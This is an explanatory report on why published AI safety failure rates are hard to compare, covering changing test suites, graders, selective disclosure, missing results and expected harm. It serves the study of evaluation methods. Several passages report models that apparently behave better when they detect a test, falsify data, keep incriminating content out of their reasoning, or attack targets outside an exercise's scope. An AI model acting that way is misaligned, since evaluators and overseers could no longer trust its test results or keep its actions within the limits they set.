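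How the tester chose the new prompts can cause the opposite problem. Suppose two systems each fail 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, with only 10 failures in common, and the tester builds a suite from the 100 prompts the first system failed. If both systems repeat their earlier responses, the first will fail 100% of the new suite and the second 10%, though both failed 10% of the full list. In the same way, a suite built from the failures of year 1 systems will make year 2 systems look safer by comparison. The old suite then gives a better comparison, unless it has the same flaw.

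If there is no reason to trust one suite more, the average of the two splits is a reasonable summary, here 21.5 points for the change in suite and 3.5 for the change in systems. The tester should still publish both splits, especially if one shows the systems getting better and the other shows them getting worse. Often the tester can calculate only one split, because developers have withdrawn the year 1 systems and only the year 2 systems can be tested on both suites.

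The 2 or 5 points attributed to the systems still combine changes in the systems that remained with the effects of systems entering and leaving the group. The tester can separate these with the three-part split, using results from a single test suite.

Bridging also adds chance error. If each estimate of a suite's effect has a margin of error of 4 points, a series that spans four suite changes has a margin of about 8 points (4 × √4), assuming the errors are independent. It is therefore better to make large, infrequent changes to a suite than small ones every few months.

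### What happened when OpenAI changed its tests

OpenAI introduced a harder test set, Production Benchmarks, in the ChatGPT agent card in July 2025. Its prompts are long conversations that resemble real use, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI scored ChatGPT agent on both the old set and the new one, so the card contains a bridging run.

Averaged across categories, ChatGPT agent's unsafe rate was 0.2% on the standard set and 10.0% on the new one. These rates are per attempt, and the two sets' categories don't match exactly. Its predecessor, o3, performed about equally well on the standard set but averaged 17.7% on the new one.

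Between o3 and ChatGPT agent, the unsafe rate didn't change on the standard set but fell by 7.7 points on the new set. The standard set had almost no room to show an improvement, so some of that fall is probably real. But o3 was one of the existing models when OpenAI collected the difficult cases for the new set, which may have made o3 look worse than it was. Publishing both figures is more honest than averaging them, since an average wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

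OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, also reported both sets and repeated a plan to stop publishing the older one. By April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported only the harder set for forbidden content. To a reader without the overlapping results, models that had been almost perfect would suddenly seem to fail one time in ten.

OpenAI warns that the new error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model broke the harassment policy in 17.8% of responses on the challenging prompts. That is over 300 times the rate OpenAI estimated for ordinary conversation turns, which was about 0.056% before any other safeguards.

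The estimates for ordinary traffic are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts harassment at about 8.6 in 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below the April estimate for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI changed its estimation method considerably between the two and says they aren't comparable. When it applied the new method to both models, it found no significant change in harassment.

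Even a single model's scores on the same named benchmark can change. These are GPT-5.5's unsafe rates in the two cards:

| Category | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Hate | 13.2% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 4.1% | 8.3% |

A 5% cut-off would reverse GPT-5.5's verdict in all three categories. OpenAI says that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of older models, and that results vary between runs. It also merged its hate and harassment tests in July. The 13.2% was a false alarm because it came from requests to translate offensive text, and OpenAI's policies allow such translations.

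The July card says scores outside its own table generally aren't comparable with those inside it. Scores within the table may not be comparable with each other either. Those for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to April's in every category, including the merged one for hate, which suggests that OpenAI copied them instead of rerunning the tests. To avoid this doubt, a developer could rerun the tests on every model in the table or give the date and suite version for each score.

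### Changes of grader, instructions and attack

A test suite can change even when its prompts stay the same, for example when the grader changes. OpenAI made the grader stricter for a multilingual test of expert knowledge, and says in the ChatGPT agent card that an earlier model would score around 3% lower under the new grader. OpenAI did not adjust that model's old score, so a new model that performed equally well would have looked about 3% worse.

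A change of grader is the easiest to adjust for, because the tester can apply the new grader to stored responses without running any system again. OpenAI did something similar with HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice. In April 2026 it began to deduct points for long answers and recalculated the scores of earlier models. Among the five models listed, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the deduction and the lowest after it. Comparing an adjusted score with an old unadjusted one could therefore reverse the order of two models.

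Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often four models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions, while working in simulated office software. OpenAI ran the test with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
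| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

If a model counts as failing when its rate is above 10%, 75% of the models fail without the policy and none fail with it. Smaller wording changes can also have a large effect. AISI tested how often Astra attacked targets outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

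Testers also strengthen their attacks. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test that used known, fixed techniques with one in which the attacker adapts during a conversation. The change was sensible, because ChatGPT agent had resisted at least 98.7% of attempts in each category of the old test. But a lower score on the new test would be little evidence of a change in the models. In August 2026, OpenAI was still revising the new test and called its results "directional rather than definitive".

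A test suite's version number should cover the prompts, grader, instructions, attack, number of tries and how much reasoning the model may do before answering. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting offered to users because most use is at that setting. Scores at a higher setting could be quite different.

### Linking suites through shared prompts

Full bridging runs require a lot of testing and are impossible for systems that no longer exist. An easier method is to keep some old prompts in the new suite. Suppose a new suite of 300 prompts includes 60 from the old one (again, the numbers are invented). The year 1 systems responded badly to 10% of those 60, and the year 2 systems responded badly to 11%. The year 2 systems also responded badly to 25% of the 240 new prompts. Most of the apparent deterioration comes from the new prompts.

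The tester can also get comparable failure shares by applying the failure rule to only the 60 prompts shared by both years. This requires stored results for every prompt, since an overall pass or fail can't be broken down by prompt later. The shares will be less precise than those from a full suite and, under an any-failure rule, usually lower.

The shared prompts need to resemble the rest of the old suite and to have kept the same difficulty. Leaks are a particular danger because these prompts have been in use longest. If the failure rate falls sharply on five of the 60 shared prompts but barely changes on the other 55, the five have probably leaked, and the tester should exclude them when linking the old and new results.

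Item response theory takes this idea further by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Exam boards use it to compare candidates who sat different papers. Someone who scores 60% on a hard paper may be more able than someone who scores 80% on an easy one. Exam boards can estimate which of the two is more able if enough candidates answer questions from both papers.

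Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI capabilities. They treated a whole benchmark, instead of a single question, as the item, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 2, a 46-point drop due only to the harder benchmark.

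Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method depends on overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models.

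The results broadly matched people's experience of which models are better, but the method has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and low scores give little information about exactly how hard a test is. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

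A safety version would estimate each system's resistance to unsafe requests instead of its capability. Each type of harm would probably need its own scale, since GPT-5.1's unsafe rate in the April card was zero for extremism and 29.4% for harassment. Different testers would also have to run some of the same dated model versions on their suites and publish the results for each prompt.

Safety tests also have a problem with no close equivalent in exams. A system may give a safe response because it refuses to give the harmful one or because it can't. Yu and colleagues note that GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design, so it would look very resistant on this scale. The tester would need to measure separately whether each system can do the task at all.

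The other problem is that the formula gives each prompt the same difficulty for every model, but attackers tailor prompts to particular models. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of attacks designed to work on earlier models, and says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse for that reason. Treating these attacks as equally hard for all three models would exaggerate Astra's advantage. A safety scale would work better with prompts written without any particular model in mind.

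If these problems can be solved, testers can use the scale to estimate the share of systems that fail. They pick a reference suite, predict each system's score on it and apply the usual failure rule.

### A fixed set of prompts or the wider population

A test result can describe how a system did on particular prompts or how it would do on similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering US government, summarises benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions.

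The uncertainty also depends on whether the result describes a fixed set of prompts or a larger population. Suppose a system always responds badly to 20 of 100 prompts and never to the other 80. Its failure rate on that set is 20% no matter how often the tester repeats the test. But if the 100 prompts are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin of error for that population's failure rate is about 8 percentage points.

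When a tester replaces the prompts, the failure rate can change even if the system hasn't. If a system fails on 20% of one random set of 100 prompts and 28% of another, the 8-point rise is within the margin of error of about 12 points for such a comparison, and the second set may just happen to be harder. If the rate rises from 20% to 28% on the same 100 prompts, the system's responses to those prompts did change.

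Many published intervals cover only the narrower kind of uncertainty. For its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI calculates intervals by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems. It acknowledges that this method mostly leaves out variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow, especially for small problem sets. Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that can treat the questions as a sample and also estimates how difficult each one is.

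Test results can be generalized only to the population the prompts were drawn from. A sample from OpenAI's difficult cases can support an estimate for similar difficult cases, but no statistical model can turn it into an estimate for ordinary conversations.

### Whether the old and new suites measure the same thing

Bridging can correct for a new suite being harder than the last one, but not for it measuring something else, and vague definitions make that change hard to detect. Quinn's *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* reports on a review of more than 440 benchmarks by researchers at AISI and several universities. About half aimed to measure abstract ideas, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so some reported differences may be due to chance.

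Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) documented their blind spots. They also criticise the use of refusal rates as a stand-in for real-world outcomes. If an old suite counts refusals and its replacement measures whether answers would help someone do harm, a system that gives safe, general information would fail the first and pass the second.

A bridging run is a partial check on whether the old and new results can be compared. If the systems rank in nearly the same order on both suites, the new suite is probably a harder version of the old one. If the order changes a lot, and by more than chance would explain, subtracting an average difference of 20 or 23 points doesn't make the results comparable. It would then be better to start a new series and tell readers that it is new.

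### When models recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model responds badly 20% of the time in ordinary use but never when it detects a test. If it detects 10% of tests in year 1 and a newer version detects 50% in year 2, the measured rate of bad responses falls from 18% to 10% while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. In a bridging run, this fall would count as an improvement in the systems, because the suite is unchanged.

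Recent results are consistent with the rise in test recognition that Bengio and colleagues reported. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't consider low rates like Astra's substantial evidence either way, because of this test awareness and because it had only three days for testing. The OpenAI card that reports these results cautions against treating an absence of failures as proof of reliability.

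Testers can compare results with and without the cases in which a model showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI simulated Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra received 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement on these tasks. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

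Recognising a test could also raise the measured failure rate. A model may be more careless when it treats its environment as simulated than when it handles a customer's files. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its cybersecurity exercise was a simulation, but couldn't yet tell how much this influenced its attacks. Until testers know whether recognition raises or lowers the failure rate, they can publish that rate alongside how often systems recognised the test at each date.

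## Allowing for results that are not published

Even if a tester defines the population, the failure rule and the test suite, the share of systems that fail can be misleading. Developers and testers keep many results private, and these may differ systematically from the results they publish.

### How selective publication distorts the share

Suppose developers test 1,000 systems and 400 fail, but the developers publish only 10% of the failures and 30% of the passes (invented numbers). The public record then contains 40 failures and 180 passes, which gives a failure share of 18% when the true share is 40%. In general, if p is the true share, and f and g are the fractions of failing and passing results that become public,

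published share = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × g)

When f and g are equal, they cancel out and the published share equals p, so a low publication rate doesn't by itself bias the share. If developers published a random 2% of their results, the 20 public results would give an imprecise but unbiased estimate. The bias comes from the difference between f and g, which outsiders usually can't measure without seeing the private results.

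The distortion can be large with real scores too. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* lists jailbreak resistance scores for seven models tested by the AI testing company Holistic AI. Three scored 97% or more (Claude, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.5), and the other four scored 87%, 84%, 42% and 32%. If a model needs 90% to pass, four of the seven (57%) fail, but the failure share would be zero if only the three best scores were public.

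### A count of Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 AI models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. For nine of those 31 (1.1% of all 857), the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 may have come with statements too general to count.

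Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. SemiAnalysis listed 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and searched their model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A release counted only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the developer had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but that statement doesn't give a result for any particular model.

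SemiAnalysis warned that finding no published result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Chinese developers, for example, have to give regulators results that the public doesn't see. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes "a battery of testing you have to run and submit". But he says the overwhelming majority of this work concerns political and social content, so the results may reveal little about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

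The 3.6% also depends on the counting unit. SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result toward its other sizes and versions. If a developer releases one model in eight sizes and publishes a result for only the largest, it has disclosed results for 12.5% of its releases but 100% of its model families. SemiAnalysis advised against ranking companies by their percentages because companies name sizes and versions differently. China's official registry of generative AI would give a very different denominator. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, explains that the registry lists general model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry.

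Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch, and a model released in early September 2026 had only days for a later result to appear. This short window doesn't affect the 1.1%, which counts only results available by launch. Both percentages pool almost six years of releases, so neither would show whether disclosure had improved recently.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, and nobody else seems to have published one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have released safety reports for some of their major models, but a fair count would also include their smaller and less prominent releases. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of reviewers grades companies. It puts two US companies, xAI and Meta, alongside several Chinese ones in a tier with major gaps in disclosure. The 3.6% therefore can't show how far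 China is behind the United States, or even that every US developer is ahead.

Another finding is better suited to that comparison. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding concerns only leading models, so the number of small variants doesn't affect it.

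### Bounds on the share when results are missing

Even without knowing why results are missing, a tester can calculate the lowest and highest possible failure shares. Let N be the number of systems, F the number known to have failed and M the number with no result. If every missing system would pass, the share is at its lowest, and if every one would fail, it is at its highest:

lowest share = F / N

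highest share = (F + M) / N

SemiAnalysis counted the releases with published results, but not how many of those releases failed. Suppose 10 of the 31 had failed. The failure rate among releases with published results would be 32%. Among all 857 releases, it could be anywhere from 1.2% (10/857), if none of the other 826 failed, to 97.5% (836/857), if all of them did.

The distance between the two bounds is M/N, or 96 percentage points here, whatever the 31 results are, so testing those 31 models more thoroughly wouldn't narrow it. Reducing it to 10 points would require results for at least 772 of the releases.

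A narrower range requires an assumption about the missing systems. This table shows several, still with 10 invented failures among the 31:

| Assumption about the 826 releases without a result | Failure share among all 857 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.2% to 97.5% |
| They fail exactly as often as the 31 | 32% |
| They fail at least as often as the 31 | 32% to 97.5% |
| Between 20% and 60% of them fail | 20% to 59% |
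| Each of the 31 verdicts also holds for five related releases | 7% to 85% |

People who apply the failure rate among systems with published results to all systems are assuming that the rest fail equally often. That would be reasonable if developers chose at random what to publish, but they are more likely to write a long technical report for a flagship model than for a small variant.

Systems with no published results may be at least as bad as the others if developers hide their worst results. But flagship models may fail more often than smaller ones, especially in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a small model may not be able to do the task at all. Some developers also publish bad results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a statistic from DeepSeek's own technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its models as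 on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

The 20% to 60% range is only as reliable as the evidence for it, which might come from independent tests of similar models. The assumption that each verdict holds for related releases also needs checking. TELUS Digital, which sells AI security testing, reports in its *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark* that attacks succeed substantially more often on small open-source models than on large flagships. If so, applying a flagship's pass to smaller related models would make the failure share too low.

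### Testing some of the undisclosed releases

Randomly testing some of the missing systems is a better way to narrow the range, because it replaces the assumption with a measurement. Suppose a tester draws 100 of the 826 undisclosed releases at random and 55 fail (invented numbers again). The estimate for all 857 is

(10 + 826 × 55%) / 857 = 54%

The 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the range shrinks from 1.2%–97.5% to about 45%–63%. The sample also tests the assumption that undisclosed releases fail as often as the others. A failure share of 55% in the sample is too far from 32% to be plausibly due to chance, so we would have to reject that assumption.

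This calculation works only if all the verdicts come from the same test. The 31 published results cover different risks, such as privacy or jailbreaks, so "10 of 31 failed" would have no clear meaning until someone applied one failure rule to all of them. The tester should therefore run the new suite on those 31 releases too.

Some of the 100 sampled releases may be untestable because the developer has withdrawn them or never offered them to outsiders. If the tester can get access to only 80 and 44 of those fail, the share for the full sample lies between 44% and 64%, before any allowance for sampling error. Replacing the unavailable releases with ones that are easier to find would hide this uncertainty. Open-weight models are the easiest to get access to, since a tester can download them without asking the developer.

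### Results before and after safeguards

A developer that publishes results still chooses which version to test, and with which settings and safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report test results from both before and after safeguards are added. The first show what the model could do for someone who got around its protections, and the second show whether those protections work.

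Either result alone can make a system look safer than it is. When a model knows too little to be dangerous, as GPT-2 does, its safe responses do not show whether the same safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. A model with strong safeguards may be very dangerous without them, which matters most for open-weight models.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that developers have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied. They set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary.

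| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered | Above the knowledge threshold | Above the compliance threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | No | No |

The failure share is 50% if failing means exceeding the knowledge threshold, and 25% if it means exceeding the compliance threshold. OpenAI could publish only the compliance result and report that o1 passed, while a critic could publish only the knowledge result and report that it failed. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through an API if OpenAI kept the weights secure.

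In July 2025, they found that few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported only what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do, while Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba gave only basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek gave no results of either kind for R1. Meta wrote one sentence about Llama 3.1, reporting no meaningful uplift to malicious actors. It's unclear whether such a sentence would count as a "substantive conclusion" under SemiAnalysis's criteria, so a count of US releases would include the same kind of borderline cases.

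The distinction between results before and after safeguards matters for DeepSeek's later jailbreak figure. According to Lingua Sinica, the company says that an added "risk control system" resolves the problem. If that system runs on DeepSeek's servers, it doesn't protect downloaded copies of the model. In that case, a failure share for DeepSeek's own app should use the result after safeguards, and a failure share for downloaded copies should use the result before them.

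Developers have reasons other than hiding failures for withholding results. Details of a dangerous-capability test may help an attacker, and running every test on every size of a model costs money that might do more good elsewhere. Publishing can also hurt a developer even when its systems are relatively safe. If it publishes twenty results and two are bad, journalists can report those two failures but have none to report about a competitor that publishes nothing.

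Governments can also keep results from being published. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, built a public list of security vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai now says on its website that future findings will appear through state databases. These were flaws in other people's software, not failed safety tests, but the case shows that developers don't always choose whether a result is published. Colville still thinks Chinese developers are too opaque, because many withhold the details of their internal safety tests.

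### Evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to make a model look good, but they often need a developer's permission to test it before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

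Short tests find fewer problems. In an invented example, if an evaluator needs 20 hours on average to discover a serious flaw, and discovery is equally likely at any moment, a 40-hour test will find it about 86% of the time and a 10-hour test about 39% of the time. Cutting the time could therefore more than halve the number of models that fail, even if no one is pressured to hide a result. Axios gives no example of an evaluator suppressing a finding, so its evidence shows a conflict of interest and a lack of time rather than dishonest reporting.

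Some evaluators publish results without naming the models. The UK's AISI did this with its jailbreak tests. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, did the same with most of the results that ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes. In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 models from three companies and rated one as "controllable risk", three as low risk and nine as medium risk. Companies volunteer for its tests, so those that expect to do badly can stay away.

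Anonymous results can narrow the bounds on a failure share even though a buyer can't use them to choose a model, provided that the models are in the population and the tester doesn't count them twice. Anonymity may also bring in companies that would otherwise refuse to take part. However, these results wouldn't count as disclosure under SemiAnalysis's criteria, because a reader can't match them to a named model.

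Evaluators can also choose which topics to publish. CAICT's benchmark had covered topics such as "appeal for power", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10%. Readers can't tell whether the other results were worrying, unremarkable or never collected.

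### Vendors, campaigners and the press

Companies that sell security testing gain from high failure figures. TELUS Digital, which presents continuous testing as the solution, reports that all 34 models it tested were exploitable, with attack success rates from 1.3% to 92.9%. It made more than 620,000 attacks, or about 18,000 per model if it divided them evenly. After so many attempts, a failure share of 100% was almost inevitable, as it was in the agent competitions.

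In the vendor's defence, few others would pay for a test of that size, and TELUS Digital also published the range, which is much more useful to a buyer than the claim that everything failed. It reports an average success rate of 19.9% for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and 55.1% for the rest. Vendors also publish good news, as Holistic AI did when it reported that two of the seven models it tested resisted every jailbreak. A vendor's figures can be accurate, but readers should check who chose the models and the attacks, and whether the vendor also publishes unremarkable results.

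Campaigners tend to treat missing evidence as evidence of a problem. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay arguing for mandatory safety policies in China, claims that DeepSeek did "no documented safety testing whatsoever" before releasing the weights of its V3.2 model. That claim covers only documented testing, but the essay also claims that Chinese companies are not testing dangerous capabilities before deployment, which missing documents can't establish.

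If a developer has a duty to show that its product is safe, secret tests don't meet that duty, however thorough they are. On that basis, a regulator could reasonably refuse approval to all 826 releases without a published result, but it couldn't reasonably report that they had all failed a safety test.

News coverage of the SemiAnalysis count claimed more than the count showed. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, told Russian readers that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. He used the smaller of the two counts, nine releases, and added that the rest "didn't wait", which suggests that their developers skipped testing. *Reuters* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, ran under a headline accusing Chinese companies of hiding the truth about their models' safety.

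Other outlets were more careful. Much of the coverage relied on a Reuters article, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, in which Baptista states near the top that the count measures disclosure and not whether companies tested their models. Arab48 called it a disclosure gap in its headline. Journalists also don't always choose the most alarming number. TechRepublic announced in its headline that one Chinese model had matched or beaten Claude and GPT, although two others in the same test had resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks. Because a headline has room for only one striking figure, a set of failure shares collected from headlines will be unrepresentative.

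### Announcing tests and publishing every run

Testers can limit selective reporting by announcing in advance which systems they will test, with which suite and failure rule, and when they will publish. If they announce 40 systems and publish results for only 28, readers know that 12 are missing and can calculate the bounds on the failure rate. Without the announcement, testers could present the 28 as the whole sample. They can still keep the prompts secret. However, developers could temporarily strengthen the safeguards on the listed systems, so it may be better to give the list to an independent body and release it only after testing.

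Testers should also publish every run, because results vary by chance. Suppose a system passes a 100-prompt test if it gives no more than three bad responses. If the responses are independent, a system that gives bad responses to 5% of prompts passes a single run about 26% of the time. But if its developer can run the test five times and publish the best result, it passes about 77% of the time. A critic can likewise run the test five times and publish the worst result. A system that gives bad responses to only 2% of prompts fails a single run about 14% of the time, but fails at least one of five about 53% of the time.

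A report can cover every run without reproducing every dangerous response. The number of runs, the date and settings of each, and the resulting rates are enough to reveal this kind of selection.

Neither remedy gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government institutes get access to versions without safeguards, under strict security. Chan told Axios that short testing windows and limited connections both seemed to result from the voluntary arrangement, so a legal right of access might do more than asking companies for extra days. Such a right would also let evaluators publish bad results without worrying about losing access next time. But wider access to a model without safeguards creates more opportunities to steal it. FAR.AI, which published the proposal by Bowen and colleagues, also tests models itself and so has an interest in better access.

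Requiring developers to disclose their results is the most direct way to deal with missing ones. In *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require all covered frontier developers to release transparency reports, and larger ones to undergo an annual independent compliance audit. How much this would help in calculating failure shares depends on whether the reports must include results for each named model.

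### How a disclosure duty can move the share

A duty to publish can change the published failure share on the day it takes effect, even if no system changes. In the example with 1,000 systems, developers voluntarily published 40 failures and 180 passes. If a new law made them publish every result, the published failure share would rise from 18% to 40%. A journalist could then report that AI failures had more than doubled since the law, and opponents of the law could blame it for the increase.

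The share of failures can also fall. Suppose the public record contains 100 results, including 40 failures, and a new law requires only large developers to publish theirs. They add 200 results, including 20 failures, which lowers the share from 40% to 20% (60 of 300). Large developers' systems may always have been safer, so the fall doesn't show that the law improved anything.

Developers may also respond to a disclosure law by changing what they do. If the law requires them to publish the results of any test they run but doesn't require them to run one, they could avoid bad results by testing less. If it requires a result for every named model, they could release several sizes under one name. Specifying the tests and the counting unit would make both harder, though a required test can become outdated.

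The three-part split used for systems that enter and leave the population can separate the effect of a new duty from a change in the systems. Systems with public results both before and after the law are the survivors, and those whose results are newly public are the entrants. In the first example, 220 systems had public results before the law, with a failure share of 18.2%. Of the other 780, 360 failed, or 46.2%. If the 220 get the same verdicts as before, the newly public results contribute

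780/1,000 × (46.2% − 18.2%) = 21.8 percentage points

which is the whole increase. If developers also have to release the private results they already held when the law took effect, testers can recalculate the earlier share and compare it with the later one directly.

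## From failed tests to harm in use

A failure share is the proportion of systems that fail a test. The harm those systems do also depends on how often people put them in the tested situation, how often the systems then respond badly and how bad the consequences are.

### Exposure, failure rate and severity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of conversations in which someone asks a chatbot for help with an attack. Expected harm over a period is

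expected harm = E₁r₁s₁ + E₂r₂s₂ + …

Each term covers one system. E is its exposure, r is its failure rate per exposure, and s is severity, the average harm per failure. That average includes harmless failures, which may be most of them, because a user can ignore a bad answer or already know what is in it. A system that fails in several ways needs a separate term for each kind of failure.

Here is an invented example with two chatbots:

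| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations in a year | 500 million | 1 million |
| Share in which the tested situation arises | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exposure | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate per exposure | 2% | 60% |
| Bad responses | 10,000 | 600 |
| Average severity, in points | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm, in points | 10,000 | 12,000 |

With a 10% cut-off, A passes and B fails, so the failure share is 50%. But A gives about 17 times as many bad responses as B. B is more harmful overall only because its bad responses are much more severe, perhaps because it is a more capable model. If the severity of B's bad responses were 10 points instead of 20, A would be more harmful.

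If A's developer halved A's failure rate, total expected harm would fall by 23%, but the failure share would stay at 50%. If B's developer withdrew B, the failure share would fall to zero. Expected harm would also fall, unless B's users got the same help from another system.

Usage weights capture only part of exposure, because two equally popular systems can get very different requests. A companion app for lonely teenagers probably has more conversations about self-harm than a coding assistant with the same number of users.

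### What a clean test leaves possible

Rare failures are hard to measure. If a system has no failures in a set of independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A system with no failures in 10,000 trials could therefore still fail about 3 times in 10,000.

If the trials were a random sample of ordinary conversations, that rate would allow anywhere from zero to 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. If the trials all used dangerous prompts, the bound applies only to dangerous conversations. A billion conversations would include a million of those if they made up one in 1,000, and up to 300 of them would be failures. Applying the bound to all conversations would therefore exaggerate the possible harm a thousandfold.

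A tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 100 per billion ordinary conversations.

OpenAI has tried to get closer to this scale with deployment simulation, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply and have a new model write a replacement, which a grader then checks. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the method to public conversations. It reports that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 3 in 100,000, which is the same calculation as above with ten times as many trials.

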